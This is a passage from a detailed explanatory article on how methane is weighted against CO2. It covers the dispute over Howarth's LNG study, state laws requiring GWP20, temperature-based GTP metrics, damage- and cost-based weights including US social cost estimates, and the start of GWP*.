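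EDF's chief scientist, Steven Hamburg, told Clark that the study "clearly was a factor" in the pause. The White House did not comment. Howarth makes a narrower claim in the published paper, that officials used an early version as evidence that LNG emissions needed more study.

The most detailed criticism came in July 2024 from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours technological solutions to environmental problems. *A Major Paper on Liquified Natural Gas Emissions Is Riddled with Errors* objected that Howarth had used a leak rate of 4.6% and attributed all of the methane to gas, although the same wells also produce oil. The scientists who measured those leaks had warned against this. The critique also found that he had swapped two digits in the distance to Shanghai, making the voyage 1,500 kilometres too long, and that he had assumed unusually small tankers. Its author preferred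 a leak rate of 2.28%, after assigning some of the methane to other fuels made from the same gas.

Howarth accepted part of this. He had already lowered the leak rate to 2.8% in May 2024, after comments from the journal's reviewers. The published paper gives the correct distance but keeps the small tankers and the comparison by heat. The 4.6% figure probably played no part in the January pause, because Storrow reported in early February that Howarth's analysis assumed 2.6%. The Breakthrough Institute conceded that Howarth was "mostly right" that other studies used outdated leak rates, and later corrected one of its own pipeline figures.

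Industry groups were harsher. Dan Byers of the US Chamber of Commerce told Storrow that arguing with people who denied the benefits of replacing coal with gas felt like a "flat earth situation". Howarth replied to such critics that DOE's 2019 study relied on unverified figures from the oil and gas industry. After the paper appeared, Republican leaders in Congress wrote to DOE questioning its science. Howarth called these attacks "bizarre" in an interview with Portuondo (2024), in *Q&A*.

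DOE published a new assessment in December 2024, at the end of the year-long pause. Resources for the Future's *Unpacking the Department of Energy's Report on US Liquefied Natural Gas Exports* (2025) concluded that DOE was probably still underestimating methane emissions.

Both sides had backers with an interest in the outcome. The Park Foundation, which a pro-gas blog, energysecurityfreedom, calls fiercely opposed to fossil fuels, funded Howarth's 2011 and 2024 papers. Howarth himself says openly that he wants his research to influence policy and that the world should stop using gas. The same blog acknowledges that Cheniere, the largest American LNG exporter, funded a rival study that the blog prefers. The American Petroleum Institute, an oil and gas lobby group, promoted the Breakthrough critique in *Report Undermines Justification for President Biden's LNG Pause* (2024), which described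 the think tank as "Bill Gates-funded". These interests are a reason to check the numbers, and outsiders were able to do so. The critique's author rebuilt Howarth's model from his published equations and found the mistakes.

### The 2026 letter and the state laws

New York's climate law of 2019 required officials to use GWP20, and to count methane that leaks in other states when gas is produced for New York. Howarth had helped draft the methane rules. When he, Jacobson and 65 other experts heard that the state might weaken them, they wrote to Governor Kathy Hochul and legislative leaders on 7 March 2026. In the letter, published by Howarth Lab (2026), they called the accounting "science-based" and said it should eventually become the federal standard. But New York made major revisions to the law on 26 May, as Columbia Law School's *Unpacking New York State's Rollback of its Landmark Climate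 Law* (2026) reports.

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather had criticised the letter, mainly because he prioritises the long-term build-up of CO2, and had suggested reporting each gas separately. In their reply, Howarth and Jacobson agreed that governments should publish separate figures, which New York's law already required, but thought policymakers also needed a common unit. They gave the example of LNG, which emits 19% less CO2 than coal but 4.4 times as much methane. Someone who knows only those two figures cannot tell which fuel is worse.

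A common unit answers that question, but the answer changes with the weight. A reader who sees only the 20-year total learns that LNG is 33% worse, but not that the gap nearly vanishes over a century. Scientists at the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) have proposed always publishing the 20-year and 100-year values together, like the two numbers in a blood-pressure reading. According to EDF's *Paper Proposes Two-Value Reporting Standard for Global Warming Potential*, GWP100 hides methane's near-term effects, while GWP20 alone can exaggerate its long-term role. Two totals would have given officials a fairer picture of LNG, though a cap or a tax would still need a single weight.

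Howarth and Jacobson name California and Maryland as the only other states that require GWP20 by law. California's rule comes from SB 1383, a 2016 law that set targets for short-lived pollutants such as methane, soot and some refrigerants. The state's 2017 strategy for meeting them uses 20-year weights because cutting these pollutants slows warming quickly. Since the targets cover only short-lived pollutants, the weights do not determine how much extra CO2 California may emit in return for cutting methane.

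Maryland went further and applied the 20-year weight to its overall climate plan. The statute, as published by FindLaw, requires officials to estimate the state's emissions cuts using methane's 20-year value from the latest IPCC assessment. Maryland's value therefore changes whenever the IPCC revises it, unlike the value in the Paris rules. The rule dates from 2022, according to the Maryland Department of the Environment (2022), not 2021, as Howarth and Jacobson state. The same law requires Maryland to cut emissions to 60% below 2006 levels by 2031.

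Howarth and Jacobson's list also leaves out New Jersey. The state passed a law in 2019 whose title calls for a 20-year horizon and the IPCC's most recent values (New Jersey State Library, *Requires State to use 20-year time horizon*, 2019).

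## The case for weighting by temperature at a target date

GWP20 and GWP100 both add up forcing, but governments have set their main climate goals in degrees. The European Union said in 2005 that the world should warm by no more than 2°C above its pre-industrial level, and the Paris Agreement set a similar limit ten years later. Also in 2005, Keith Shine, Jan Fuglestvedt and colleagues proposed the global temperature change potential (GTP), which compares gases by the temperature change they cause at a chosen date. Compared with its weight under GWP100, a tonne of methane counts for about a fifth as much if that date is a century away and about one and a half times as much if it is 24 years away.

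### The formula and its two versions

The IPCC's *The Global Temperature Potential* (2007) defines the GTP as a ratio of two temperature changes:

GTP(H) = ΔT_gas(H) ÷ ΔT_CO2(H)

ΔT(H) is the change in the average surface temperature H years after the emission. To estimate it, scientists take the same forcing curve that they use for a GWP and combine it with a response function, R, which describes how the surface warms and then cools after a brief burst of forcing:

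ΔT_gas(H) = ∫₀ᴴ RF_gas(t) × R(H − t) dt

The warming from a pulse of forcing shrinks over time as heat escapes to space or sinks into the deep ocean. Forcing just before the target date therefore counts for more than forcing decades earlier, whereas a GWP counts both equally.

Shine and his colleagues proposed two versions of the metric. The pulse version compares one-off releases of equal mass. The sustained version compares emissions that start on the same day and continue at the same yearly rate until the target date. Over 100 years, the two versions give methane very different weights.

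### Why a methane pulse counts for so little after a century

The IPCC published the temperature changes behind its 2021 GTP values. For a release of a billion tonnes of each gas, they are:

| Years after release | Warming from methane | Warming from CO2 | Methane's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00473°C | 0.000428°C | 11 |
| 100 | 0.00212°C | 0.000395°C | 5.4 |

After 50 years, less than 2% of the methane is still in the air, and after 100 years almost none is. Some warming remains because the ocean absorbed heat while the methane was there and releases it slowly. In provisional figures from a talk by Shine (2009), *Estimating carbon equivalent emissions and quantifying climate benefits*, methane's 100-year GTP was zero in a simple model without a deep ocean, and adding a deep ocean raised it to 3.

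Warming from CO2 barely fades because about 40% of the gas is still in the air after a century. Between years 50 and 100, warming from CO2 falls by 8%, while warming from methane falls by 55%. Methane's 100-year GTP is therefore 5.4, compared with a GWP100 of 27.9 calculated on the same basis. Methane's GTP falls as the horizon lengthens because the warming it causes fades, whereas its GWP falls because the accumulated forcing from CO2 keeps growing.

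### Why the sustained version comes out close to GWP100

When emissions continue at a steady rate, the forcing in year 100 equals the summed forcing from a single release, which is why GWP100 also works for lasting changes. Temperature adds up in the same way:

ΔT_sustained(H) = ∫₀ᴴ ΔT_pulse(t) dt

The calculation therefore includes the early decades, which the pulse version leaves out. Peters (2011), in *The integrated global temperature change potential (iGTP) and relationships between emission metrics*, used conservation of energy to explain why the result is so close to a GWP. The summed forcing from a release is the total heat it has added to the climate system. By any later date, some of that heat has gone back to space, in proportion to the summed surface warming, and the rest is in the ocean. Once most of the heat has gone back to space, summed warming is nearly proportional to summed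 forcing.

Peters and his co-authors calculated these weights for methane, using the IPCC's 2007 data:

| Horizon | GWP | Sustained GTP | Pulse GTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 72 | 81 | 57 |
| 50 years | 42 | 48 | 12 |
| 100 years | 25 | 28 | 3.8 |
| 500 years | 7.7 | 9 | 1.7 |

The figures in the third row, 28 and 3.8, differ because one assumes sustained emissions and the other a single pulse. Both compare temperatures after 100 years, so the choice between forcing and temperature doesn't explain the gap. Someone deciding whether to let a pipeline leak for the next century would want the sustained figure. The pulse figure suits a trader who swaps one year's methane permit for a CO2 permit, if only the temperature in year 100 matters.

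### A horizon that shrinks each year

A fixed 100-year GTP measures the temperature effect a century after emission, so its target date moves one year later every year. If governments want to limit the temperature in a particular year, the horizon has to shrink as that year approaches. Aamaas, Peters and Fuglestvedt (2013), in *Simple emission metrics for climate impacts*, define this horizon as the target year minus the year of emission. IPCC authors called this variant "dynamic GTP" at a 2023 workshop for climate negotiators, which the UNFCCC summarises in *In-session technical workshop on findings on emission metrics* (2023).

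Suppose governments expect the temperature to peak in 2079. The weights below assume the composition of the atmosphere stays as it is now, and the last column applies them to a country that emits 4 million tonnes of methane a year.

| Year of emission | Years until 2079 | Methane's weight | 4 million tonnes of methane, in million tonnes of CO2-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 58 | 8.7 | 35 |
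| 2029 | 50 | 11 | 44 |
| 2055 | 24 | 41 | 164 |

Under GWP100, the last column would be 112 in every row. Dynamic GTP gives methane less weight than GWP100 until about 2048, and more after that. By 2072, seven years before the peak, methane's weight would be about 102.

The rise follows from methane's short life. Nearly all the methane emitted in 2021 will be gone by 2079, along with most of its warming. In 2079, about 13% of the methane emitted in 2055 will still be in the air, and much of the heat it trapped will not yet have dispersed. A government that cared only about peak temperature would therefore concentrate on CO2 in the 2020s and make its most expensive methane cuts later. The economists Manne and Richels found a similar pattern in 2001 with a model of the cheapest way to stay below a temperature limit. Shine showed that the much simpler GTP formula can approximate their result.

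### Deriving the horizon from a temperature goal

Dynamic GTP needs a target year, but the Paris Agreement only gives temperatures. Abernethy and Jackson (2022), in *Global temperature goals should determine the time horizons*, looked for the year that goes with each temperature. They took 213 scenarios from a database that the IPCC had used for its 2018 report on 1.5°C, all of which had a temperature peak before 2100. The scenarios came from ten models of the economy and climate. A straight line fitted to them gives:

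Year of peak = 1943 + 68 × peak warming in °C

For 1.5°C the peak comes in 2045, which was 24 years away when they did the calculation. Each additional tenth of a degree delays it by about seven years, so a different goal leads to a very different weight:

| Goal | Year of peak | Horizon from 2021 | Methane's GWP | Methane's pulse GTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 2045 | 24 years | 75 | 41 |
| 2°C | 2079 | 58 years | 42 | 8.7 |
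| 2.6°C | about 2120 | 100 years | 28 | 5.4 |

The last row is an extrapolation, since none of the scenarios peaked above 2.3°C. It suggests that a 100-year horizon fits a goal that no government has adopted. The other two horizons are out of date, because at the end of 2026 the 2045 peak was 19 years away and the 2079 peak was 53 years away.

Abernethy and Jackson recommend the 24-year horizon, and say that officials who must choose between 20 and 100 years should choose 20. That advice works for GWPs, because methane's GWP20 of 81 is close to its 24-year GWP of 75. But they also consider temperature-based weights more suitable than GWPs for a temperature goal, and their pulse GTPs favor GWP100 over GWP20. For 1.5°C, methane's GTP is 41, which is closer to its GWP100 of 28 than to its GWP20. For 2°C, the GTP is 8.7, so GWP100 gives methane about three times too much weight and GWP20 about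 nine times too much.

The press coverage did not clearly distinguish GWP from GTP. Stanford University's *Rethinking how to measure methane's climate impact* reported that the 100-year approach used by negotiators underestimates methane's importance by up to 87%. That figure compares a 100-year GTP of 5.4 with a 24-year GTP of 41. Negotiators use GWP100, and methane's GWP100 is 63% below its 24-year GWP and about a third below its 24-year GTP.

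The fitted line also predicts the peak year of any one scenario only roughly. It explains about 60% of the variation in peak years, and Abernethy and Jackson expect nine in ten scenarios with a 1.5°C peak to reach it between 2028 and 2062. They counted every scenario equally, however likely it was. Fitting a curve instead of a line shifted the predicted peak by less than two years for goals between 1.5°C and 2°C.

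A harder question is whether to use a goal the world is likely to miss. At the 2023 workshop, a participant asked whether the 1.5°C goal meant that governments should replace GWP100. The IPCC's experts replied that if the temperature was to peak around 2050, the matching weight would be a 27-year GTP in 2023 and a 26-year GTP in 2024. According to the UNFCCC, they added that countries' current commitments were not consistent with 1.5°C, and that how to respond was not a scientific question. Abernethy and Jackson think the weight should match the agreed goal even if national pledges fall short of it.

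### What a single date leaves out

Suppose a company cuts a tonne of methane and, at a weight of 41, emits 41 extra tonnes of CO2 in exchange. The effects on temperature cancel out after 24 years. After 58 years, the extra CO2 causes 4.7 times as much warming as the methane would have, and after 100 years 7.6 times as much. If governments choose the weight for a peak in 2045 and the peak comes in 2079 instead, trades like this will have raised the peak temperature.

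A distant target date causes the opposite problem. Under the 100-year GTP of 5.4, another company could offset an extra tonne of methane by cutting 5.4 tonnes of CO2. After 24 years, the methane would be causing 7.6 times as much warming as the avoided CO2 would have caused, and warming from the two would be equal only after 100 years.

Abernethy and Jackson reply that this criticism applies to the goal rather than to the weight. The Paris Agreement sets a limit on warming, and they argue that temperatures near the peak matter most, partly because they could push the climate past thresholds for lasting change. After the peak, they suggest, governments could keep using the weight that applies at the peak. This would be a strange choice with a pulse GTP, because methane's weight approaches 118, its strength relative to CO2 at the moment of release, as the horizon shrinks to zero. Governments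 would be giving methane its greatest weight just when holding the temperature steady depended on CO2.

Another possible reply is to add up the warming over the whole period instead of measuring it at the end. This gives the same weight as the sustained GTP, which Abernethy and Jackson calculate as 78 for 1.5°C and 43 for 2°C. The GWPs for the same horizons are 75 and 42, so a GWP with a shorter horizon could give nearly the same answer without the need to model temperature. Peters and his co-authors concluded that GWP is a fairly robust and transparent choice if the aim is to limit total warming over a period.

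### Sensitivity to models and forecasts

A GTP is less certain than a GWP because it also depends on how the climate responds to forcing. Shine tested which assumptions mattered for a GTP with a fixed target year. Changing the climate's sensitivity to forcing had a "dramatic effect", and so did changing the temperature target or the assumed path of future emissions. Replacing his simple climate model with a more detailed one made less difference.

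Uncertainty about when temperature will peak makes these weights uncertain, a problem that a fixed horizon avoids. An earlier study by Tanaka and colleagues put the 2°C peak in 2064, and moving it to 2079 lowered methane's GTP by about 40% and its GWP by about 20%. For the 1.5°C goal, Abernethy and Jackson's range of peak years alone gives methane GTPs from 16 to 102.

Supporters can answer that future warming is uncertain whichever weight governments choose. A GWP looks more precise because it stops at forcing, but using it doesn't improve estimates of how much a tonne of methane will warm the planet in 2079. This answer is good enough for researchers but weaker as a defense of using the weight in a treaty, because a new estimate of climate sensitivity would change what each country had promised to do.

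### Planning around a moving weight

In the example with a 2079 peak, methane's weight rises by about 5% a year between 2029 and 2055. Abernethy and Jackson suggest that governments could update the weight at the global stocktake, their five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Each update would raise the weight by nearly 30%, almost as much as all the IPCC's revisions to methane's GWP100 between 1995 and 2013 combined.

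A gas company could plan for a rising weight if governments published the values decades in advance, as some do with a rising carbon price. But the schedule would be reliable only if governments kept to the target year. If in 2029 they brought the expected peak forward from 2079 to 2053, methane's weight would jump from 11 to 41.

Dynamic GTP might not be worth the trouble. According to the UNFCCC, IPCC authors told the workshop that the metric could reduce the global cost of meeting a temperature limit by a few per cent. Even that saving depends on policymakers' foresight and on whether emitters can respond to such rapid changes in methane's weight.

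### Why GTP has not replaced GWP

In 2013 Aamaas and colleagues noted that researchers were increasingly using GTP, but that it was not yet widely used in policy or emissions accounting. *Cost-effective implementation of the Paris Agreement using flexible greenhouse gas metrics* (2020) points out that the Paris rules of 2018 allow countries to report totals in other metrics alongside GWP100, and that the rules name GTP as an example. Brazil has reported figures in GTP, but GWP100 is still the only required metric.

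One reason is that each version of GTP has a drawback that GWP100 lacks. The 100-year pulse version is easy to look up, but it does not correspond to either of the Paris temperature goals. The Öko-Institut warns that a GTP's horizon needs to match the temperature target's, and considers GWP100 well suited to ranking climate measures. Dynamic GTP matches the target, but its value changes every year. The sustained version can keep a fixed value, but that value is so close to GWP100 that governments would gain little by switching.

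The IPCC's working group on cutting emissions also kept GWP100 in its 2022 report. According to the UNFCCC, it did so because the Paris rules and most of the studies it assessed used GWP100, and because GWP100 leads to nearly the cheapest path for limiting warming to 2°C or less, "even if only accidentally so". The experts at the workshop also distinguished between updating a weight's value and changing what it measures. If governments replaced GWP100 with GTP but kept the same numerical targets, such as net zero, the effect on the climate would be different, so they would have to reconsider the targets too.

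Governments would also have to agree on a target year. The Paris Agreement calls for holding warming "well below" 2°C while pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, which lets them avoid choosing between the two. Using a GTP would require them to choose. A country that emitted 4 million tonnes of methane in 2021 would have reported 164 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent under the 1.5°C goal and 35 million under the 2°C goal.

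## The case for weighting by economic damage or by cost

Weights based on temperature still leave out the harm warming does to people and the cost of preventing it. Some economists would divide the social cost of methane (the money value of all future damage from emitting one more tonne) by the social cost of CO2, a ratio called the global damage potential. Others would have governments choose a limit on warming, then calculate which prices on methane and CO2 would meet it at the lowest cost. The ratio of those prices is the global cost potential. US government estimates imply a global damage potential for methane of about 29 in 2021 and about 8 in 2023.

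### What a physical weight leaves out

Richard Eckaus, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), raised the objection in *Comparing the Effects of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on Global Warming* (1990), published the same year that the IPCC introduced the GWP. He wrote that adding up forcing from different years is "like adding apples and oranges". Apples and oranges can be added by their value, but a GWP puts no value on forcing in any year. In effect, it treats forcing as equally costly in every year up to the horizon.

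Suppose gas A adds ten units of forcing in the first of two periods and one in the second, while gas B adds six and then five. Both add 11 units in total, so they would have the same GWP. If governments have set a limit on forcing and risk exceeding it only in the second period, gas B is five times as costly as gas A.

Richard Schmalensee, also of MIT, had worked on climate policy as a member of the White House Council of Economic Advisers. In *Comparing Greenhouse Gases for Policy Purposes*, Schmalensee (1993) wrote that counting every year before the horizon equally and ignoring every year after it "has no support in economic theory". He suspected, as Shine later did, that 100 years appealed to people because it was the middle value. He compared the IPCC's list to an old trick White House staff used, placing the option they wanted between two extremes.

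Other researchers had suggested discounting the forcing in a GWP by a fixed percentage a year. Eckaus and Schmalensee both found this arbitrary, because forcing is a physical quantity and the harm it causes doesn't necessarily shrink at that rate.

### From damage to a weight

Schmalensee worked out when a damage ratio reduces to something simple. He assumed that the gases do harm only by changing the climate, that the climate responds in proportion to small changes in forcing, and that the damage from a little extra warming grows by a constant percentage, g, each year. If r is the discount rate, the weight is:

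Weight = ∫₀^∞ RF_gas(t) × e^(−(r − g)t) dt ÷ ∫₀^∞ RF_CO2(t) × e^(−(r − g)t) dt

The overall level of damage cancels out. Two economists could disagree about whether a tenth of a degree costs a billion dollars or a trillion and still agree on methane's weight. They would only have to agree on the gap between the discount rate and the growth of damage. With the same decay curves as in the hand calculation of the GWP, the formula gives:

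| r − g | Methane's weight |
|---|---|
| 3% | 51 |
| 2% | 40 |
| 1% | 26 |
| 0.5% | 16 |

With a 3% discount rate and damage expected to grow at 2% a year, methane's weight is 26, close to its GWP100. If damage grew at 2.5%, the weight would fall to 16.

Schmalensee saw arguments for setting g either above or below the growth rate of the economy. Farming and other climate-sensitive work make up a shrinking share of output, which suggests a lower figure. But people tend to value nature more as they get richer, and each extra degree of warming may do more damage than the one before, so there is also a case for a higher one.

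### The official American figures

American agencies began regularly putting a dollar value on CO2 damage in 2008, after a court ordered one of them to consider it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began using separate values for methane in 2015. The table compares the interim values in the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases' *Technical Support Document* (2021) with those in EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). The costs are in 2020 dollars for a tonne emitted in 2020, and the last column gives the ratio of the two costs.

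| Estimate | Discount rate | CO2 | Methane | Methane's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5% | $14 | $670 | 48 |
| 2021 | 3% | $51 | $1,500 | 29 |
| 2021 | 2.5% | $76 | $2,000 | 26 |
| 2023 | 2.5% | $120 | $1,300 | 11 |
| 2023 | 2% | $190 | $1,600 | 8 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | $340 | $2,300 | 7 |

A lower discount rate raises the cost of both gases, but it raises the cost of CO2 more because a larger share of its damage lies far in the future. Between the first and third rows, the cost of CO2 rises more than fivefold, while the cost of methane triples.

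The two rows at 2.5% are not directly comparable. The 2021 discount rates stay constant, whereas EPA's 2023 rates start at the listed value and decline after the near term. EPA also replaced the earlier models of population, climate and damage.

The best-known estimates of the cost of CO2 are $51, from 2021, and $190, from 2023. Between the two, the cost of CO2 nearly quadrupled, while the cost of methane rose by only 7%. Methane's weight fell from 29 to 8 because officials had come to think CO2 far more harmful. Someone who saw only the weights might wrongly conclude that officials had stopped worrying about methane.

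Agencies could value each gas separately, so they did not need the ratio for their own work. In the 2023 estimates, 4 million tonnes of methane do $6.4 billion of damage at a 2% discount rate. An official who instead converted the methane to 112 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent and multiplied by the CO2 value of $190 per tonne would get $21.3 billion. With the 2021 values at 3%, the error would have been small, because the same shortcut gives $5.7 billion instead of $6 billion.

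### What else moves the ratio

EPA averaged the results of three damage functions, which are formulas that turn warming into money. One came from a research group called the Climate Impact Lab, one from the think tank Resources for the Future, and one from a statistical summary of earlier studies. Taken separately, they give these weights for methane emitted in 2020:

| Damage function | At 2.5% | At 2% | At 1.5% |
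|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Impact Lab | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Resources for the Future | 13 | 10 | 8.1 |
| Earlier studies | 14 | 11 | 7.8 |

At a discount rate of 2.5%, the choice of damage function can change methane's weight relative to CO2 by more than a factor of three. In the Climate Impact Lab's damage function, damage rises more steeply as the planet heats up. Methane emitted in 2020 does most of its warming while temperatures are still relatively low, whereas CO2 keeps adding warmth later, when each extra bit of warming does more harm. With this damage function, the discount rate hardly affects the weight.

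The first two damage functions give similar totals, but the contents of those totals differ more. At a 2% discount rate, the Climate Impact Lab's function puts the damage from CO2 emitted in 2030 at $233 a tonne, including $4 for agriculture. The function from Resources for the Future puts it at $219, including $103 for agriculture.

Future income affects the calculation twice. EPA sets the discount rate with a formula that economists have used since the 1920s:

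Discount rate = ρ + η × growth in consumption per person

Here ρ is how much people prefer to have things sooner, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to someone who is getting richer. If ρ is 0.2% and η is 1.2, growth of 1.5% a year gives a discount rate of 2%, and growth of 1% gives 1.4%. A forecast of slower growth makes distant harm count for more, which favours cutting CO2. But slower growth also leaves people in the future poorer, so they would pay less to avoid that harm, which has the opposite effect on the weight.

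The weight also changes with the year of emission. In EPA's averages at a 2% discount rate, methane's weight rises from 8 in 2020 to 10 in 2030, 14 in 2050 and 17 in 2080. Methane emitted later warms a hotter and richer world, where the same warming does more damage in dollars. CO2 emitted in 2020 will still be warming that world, so the cost of CO2 rises more slowly.

EPA's estimates omit the illness and crop losses caused by ground-level ozone, which methane helps to form. Including these harms would raise methane's weight in every year. GWPs also omit them, since GWPs include only the warming from this ozone. At the 2% rate, every $190 of such harm per tonne of methane would add one to its weight, and the harm would have to be worth about $3,700 a tonne to bring the weight up to 28. EPA also left out the damage that CO2 does by acidifying the oceans, though it did count the benefit of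 extra CO2 to plants. Including the ocean damage would lower methane's weight.

Schmalensee pointed out that side effects like these stop the level of climate damage from canceling out of his formula. Economists can't add the lung damage from ozone to the damage from warming without knowing how large each one is in dollars.

### The cheapest way to meet a limit

Alan Manne, an emeritus professor at Stanford, and Richard Richels of EPRI, an American energy research institute, wanted to avoid pricing the damage. In Stanford University's *Got methane?*, Manne said one can track the price of potatoes or lumber, but "it becomes very debatable how much an otter is worth". He thought people would agree more easily on a limit to warming, such as 3 degrees by 2100.

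Richels objected in *A Multi-Gas Approach to Climate Policy with and without GWPs* (2000) that a GWP stays the same whatever target governments choose and however close they are to reaching it. In *An alternative approach to establishing trade-offs among greenhouse gases* (2001), Manne and Richels instead used the computer model MERGE, which combines the warming from each gas with energy demand and the cost of new technology in nine world regions. Given a limit, the model searches for the cheapest way to stay within it. Its results include the relative price of each gas, so nobody enters a weight for methane.

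Methane's relative price starts low because, in such a model, warming has no cost until it is about to exceed the limit. If the temperature will reach the limit in 2079, an extra tonne of methane emitted in 2029 matters only through the warming that remains in 2079, which other emitters will have to offset with further cuts. The price ratios are therefore close to the dynamic GTP values, 11 for emissions in 2029 and 41 for emissions in 2055.

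The dollar price of methane rises faster still, because the price of CO2 also rises under the cheapest plan. If CO2 cost $50 a tonne in 2029 and its price rose by 3% a year, it would reach $108 in 2055, while methane would go from $550 to about $4,400. In the words of Stanford's account, Manne advised that cutting methane "doesn't really make much sense" unless the deadline is close.

If governments must keep the temperature at the limit after 2079, the prices also reflect warming in later years, most of which comes from CO2. Methane's relative price then levels off well below the 118 that dynamic GTP approaches.

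The two economic methods agree closely in the 2020s and then separate:

| Year of emission | Methane's weight by damage (EPA, 2%) | Methane's weight by a limit reached in 2079 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 or 2021 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| 2029 or 2030 | 10 | 11 |
| 2055 | 14 | 41 |

The early agreement is mostly luck, since EPA's three damage functions give values from 4 to 11 for 2020 at the same discount rate. The two methods give different results in 2055 because a damage ratio counts harm in every year, while a limit gives all the weight to the years near 2079.

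This is also the main weakness of the second method. Heatwaves in the 2040s would hurt people even if the world stayed below its warming limit, but the price of methane would not reflect that harm. Governments could partly correct this by limiting the rate of warming as well as the total, which would immediately give methane a high price.

Eckaus's formula values forcing by what it costs to stay within a limit, although *Evaluating Global Warming Potentials with historical temperature* (Tanaka, O'Neill and colleagues, 2009) lists his paper among those that balance costs against damage. He conceded that a limit gives infinite weight to going over it, but argued in its defence that future generations might have a right to a certain quality of environment, which no saving could justify taking away.

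The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) noted that models of this kind assume people know future prices. It accepted Manne and Richels's finding that trading gases by GWP does not produce the cheapest path, but added that no alternative to GWP had reached comparable status.

### The argument over assumptions

Physical scientists reply that economic weights need too many disputable steps. A GWP calculation ends at radiative forcing, but to calculate a social cost, economists must also estimate the warming, the damage in each part of the world, the price of that damage and its present value. The EPA needed projections of population and income to 2300. It ran its models 10,000 times for each combination of damage function and discount rate, and still described its results as a partial account.

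Scientists can also test a physical weight against the past. Tanaka and colleagues converted methane emissions since 1890 to CO2 using different weights, and checked which weight best reproduced the temperature record up to 2000. The best was 39, which corresponds to a horizon of 44 years. The 100-year value in use at the time, 23, gave a temperature for 2000 that was 0.13°C too low. Scientists can't test a social cost this way because nobody has a suitable record of climate damage since 1890.

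Economists reply that people who use a GWP make the same assumptions without stating them. Anyone who uses GWP100 to choose between gases is assuming that a unit of forcing does equal harm in year 1 and year 99, and none in year 101. Schmalensee added that even the physical calculation requires an economic forecast, because the forcing from an extra tonne in a future year depends on how much people will have emitted by then.

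This argument seems logically sound, but it is less helpful to a negotiator who needs a number. The American estimates imply weights from 4 to 48, a twelvefold range. With a GWP, governments can dispute only the time horizon, and moving from GWP100 to GWP20 changes methane's weight only threefold. A government that disliked a damage-based weight of 4 could find a respectable damage function that gave 14, and others would find it hard to show that the government had chosen in bad faith.

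Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty should raise or lower methane's weight. Howarth and Jacobson want methane to count for more because near-term warming might do irreversible damage. Schmalensee leaned towards cutting long-lived gases first, because if climate change turns out worse than expected, methane emitted today will soon be gone but the CO2 will remain.

Much of the disagreement disappears when the two effects being compared happen at the same time. *Temporary carbon dioxide removals to offset methane emissions* compares a tonne of methane with CO2 removed from the air for only 30 years. Measured by avoided damage, about 87 tonnes of temporary removal offset one tonne of methane, and this figure hardly changes with the discount rate, the damage estimates or future emissions. Both effects fall within the same few decades, so changing any of these assumptions affects them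 in much the same way.

### What became of the American values

The official values have changed with each president since 2017. The first Trump administration disbanded the interagency group, and EPA then tried to count only damage within the United States, at discount rates of 3% and 7%. President Biden brought the group back in 2021 and returned to counting global damage. On 20 January 2025, President Trump issued an order that disbanded the group again and withdrew its estimates, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025).

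In May, Jeffrey Clark (2025), the White House's acting head of regulation, followed this with a memo to agencies, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*. The government would no longer keep a common estimate, and agencies should not put a money value on emissions unless a law plainly required it. Clark expected such cases to be "few to none". Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, reported that the guidance revoked the $190 value for CO2.

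Clark's reasons partly repeat the physical scientists' objection. He listed eight uncertainties that he considered too great, including future economic growth, population and the right discount rate, all of which economists debate. But the first on his list was whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which climate scientists regard as settled. Lisa Friedman reported that the economist Michael Greenstone, who helped develop the social cost of carbon, said "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

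An agency that leaves climate damage out of a cost-benefit analysis gives it a value of zero, whatever its reasons. In 2008 a federal appeals court accepted that estimates varied widely, but found that the value of cutting carbon emissions was "certainly not zero". Clark told agencies to consult the Justice Department if appeals courts required them to put a monetary value on emissions.

Zycher (2026) reports in *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation* that the administration announced in late October 2026 that it would rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production. EPA had published its 2023 values as part of the economic case for those limits.

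## The case for counting changes in methane emissions

Unlike GWP, GTP and the economic weights, GWP* (pronounced "GWP star") can give different weights to tonnes of methane emitted in the same year. Under its current version, a tonne from a new source counts as about 127 tonnes of CO2, while a tonne from a source that has emitted the same amount for more than 20 years counts as about 8. Myles Allen of the University of Oxford and several colleagues introduced the method in 2016 because totals calculated with GWP100 were a poor guide to how much the planet would warm.

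### Why a single number fails

GWP100 gives methane the same weight whether its source is new or decades old, although a new source adds far more warming. *Methane and the Paris Agreement temperature goals* (Cain, Jenkins and colleagues, 2021) cites the IPCC's finding that GWP100 overstates the effect of constant methane emissions on temperature by a factor of 3 to 4 over 20 years. It understates the effect of a new source by a factor of 4 to 5 over the source's first 20 years.

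The error is worse when emissions fall quickly enough for the warming from methane to shrink. Any positive weight still converts the remaining methane into an amount of CO2, and emitting more CO2 can only add warming. GWP20 gives a larger amount and the 100-year GTP a smaller one, but neither can show cooling. *A solution to the misrepresentations of CO2-equivalent emissions of short-lived climate pollutants* (Allen, Shine and colleagues, 2018) points out that a GTP with a shrinking horizon has the same defect. Keith Shine, who had introduced the GWP, co-wrote the paper.

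### Building the formula

GWP* instead compares a steady source of methane with a single large release of CO2, because both raise the forcing to a fairly stable level. The size of that release is calculated from GWP100, under which a tonne of methane a year for a century is equivalent to 28 tonnes of CO2 a year, or 2,800 tonnes in all. Warming from CO2 depends mainly on the total emitted, so it makes little difference in the end whether those 2,800 tonnes enter the air gradually or all at once. GWP* therefore counts a permanent rise of one tonne a year in methane emissions as a one-off release of 2,800 tonnes of CO2.

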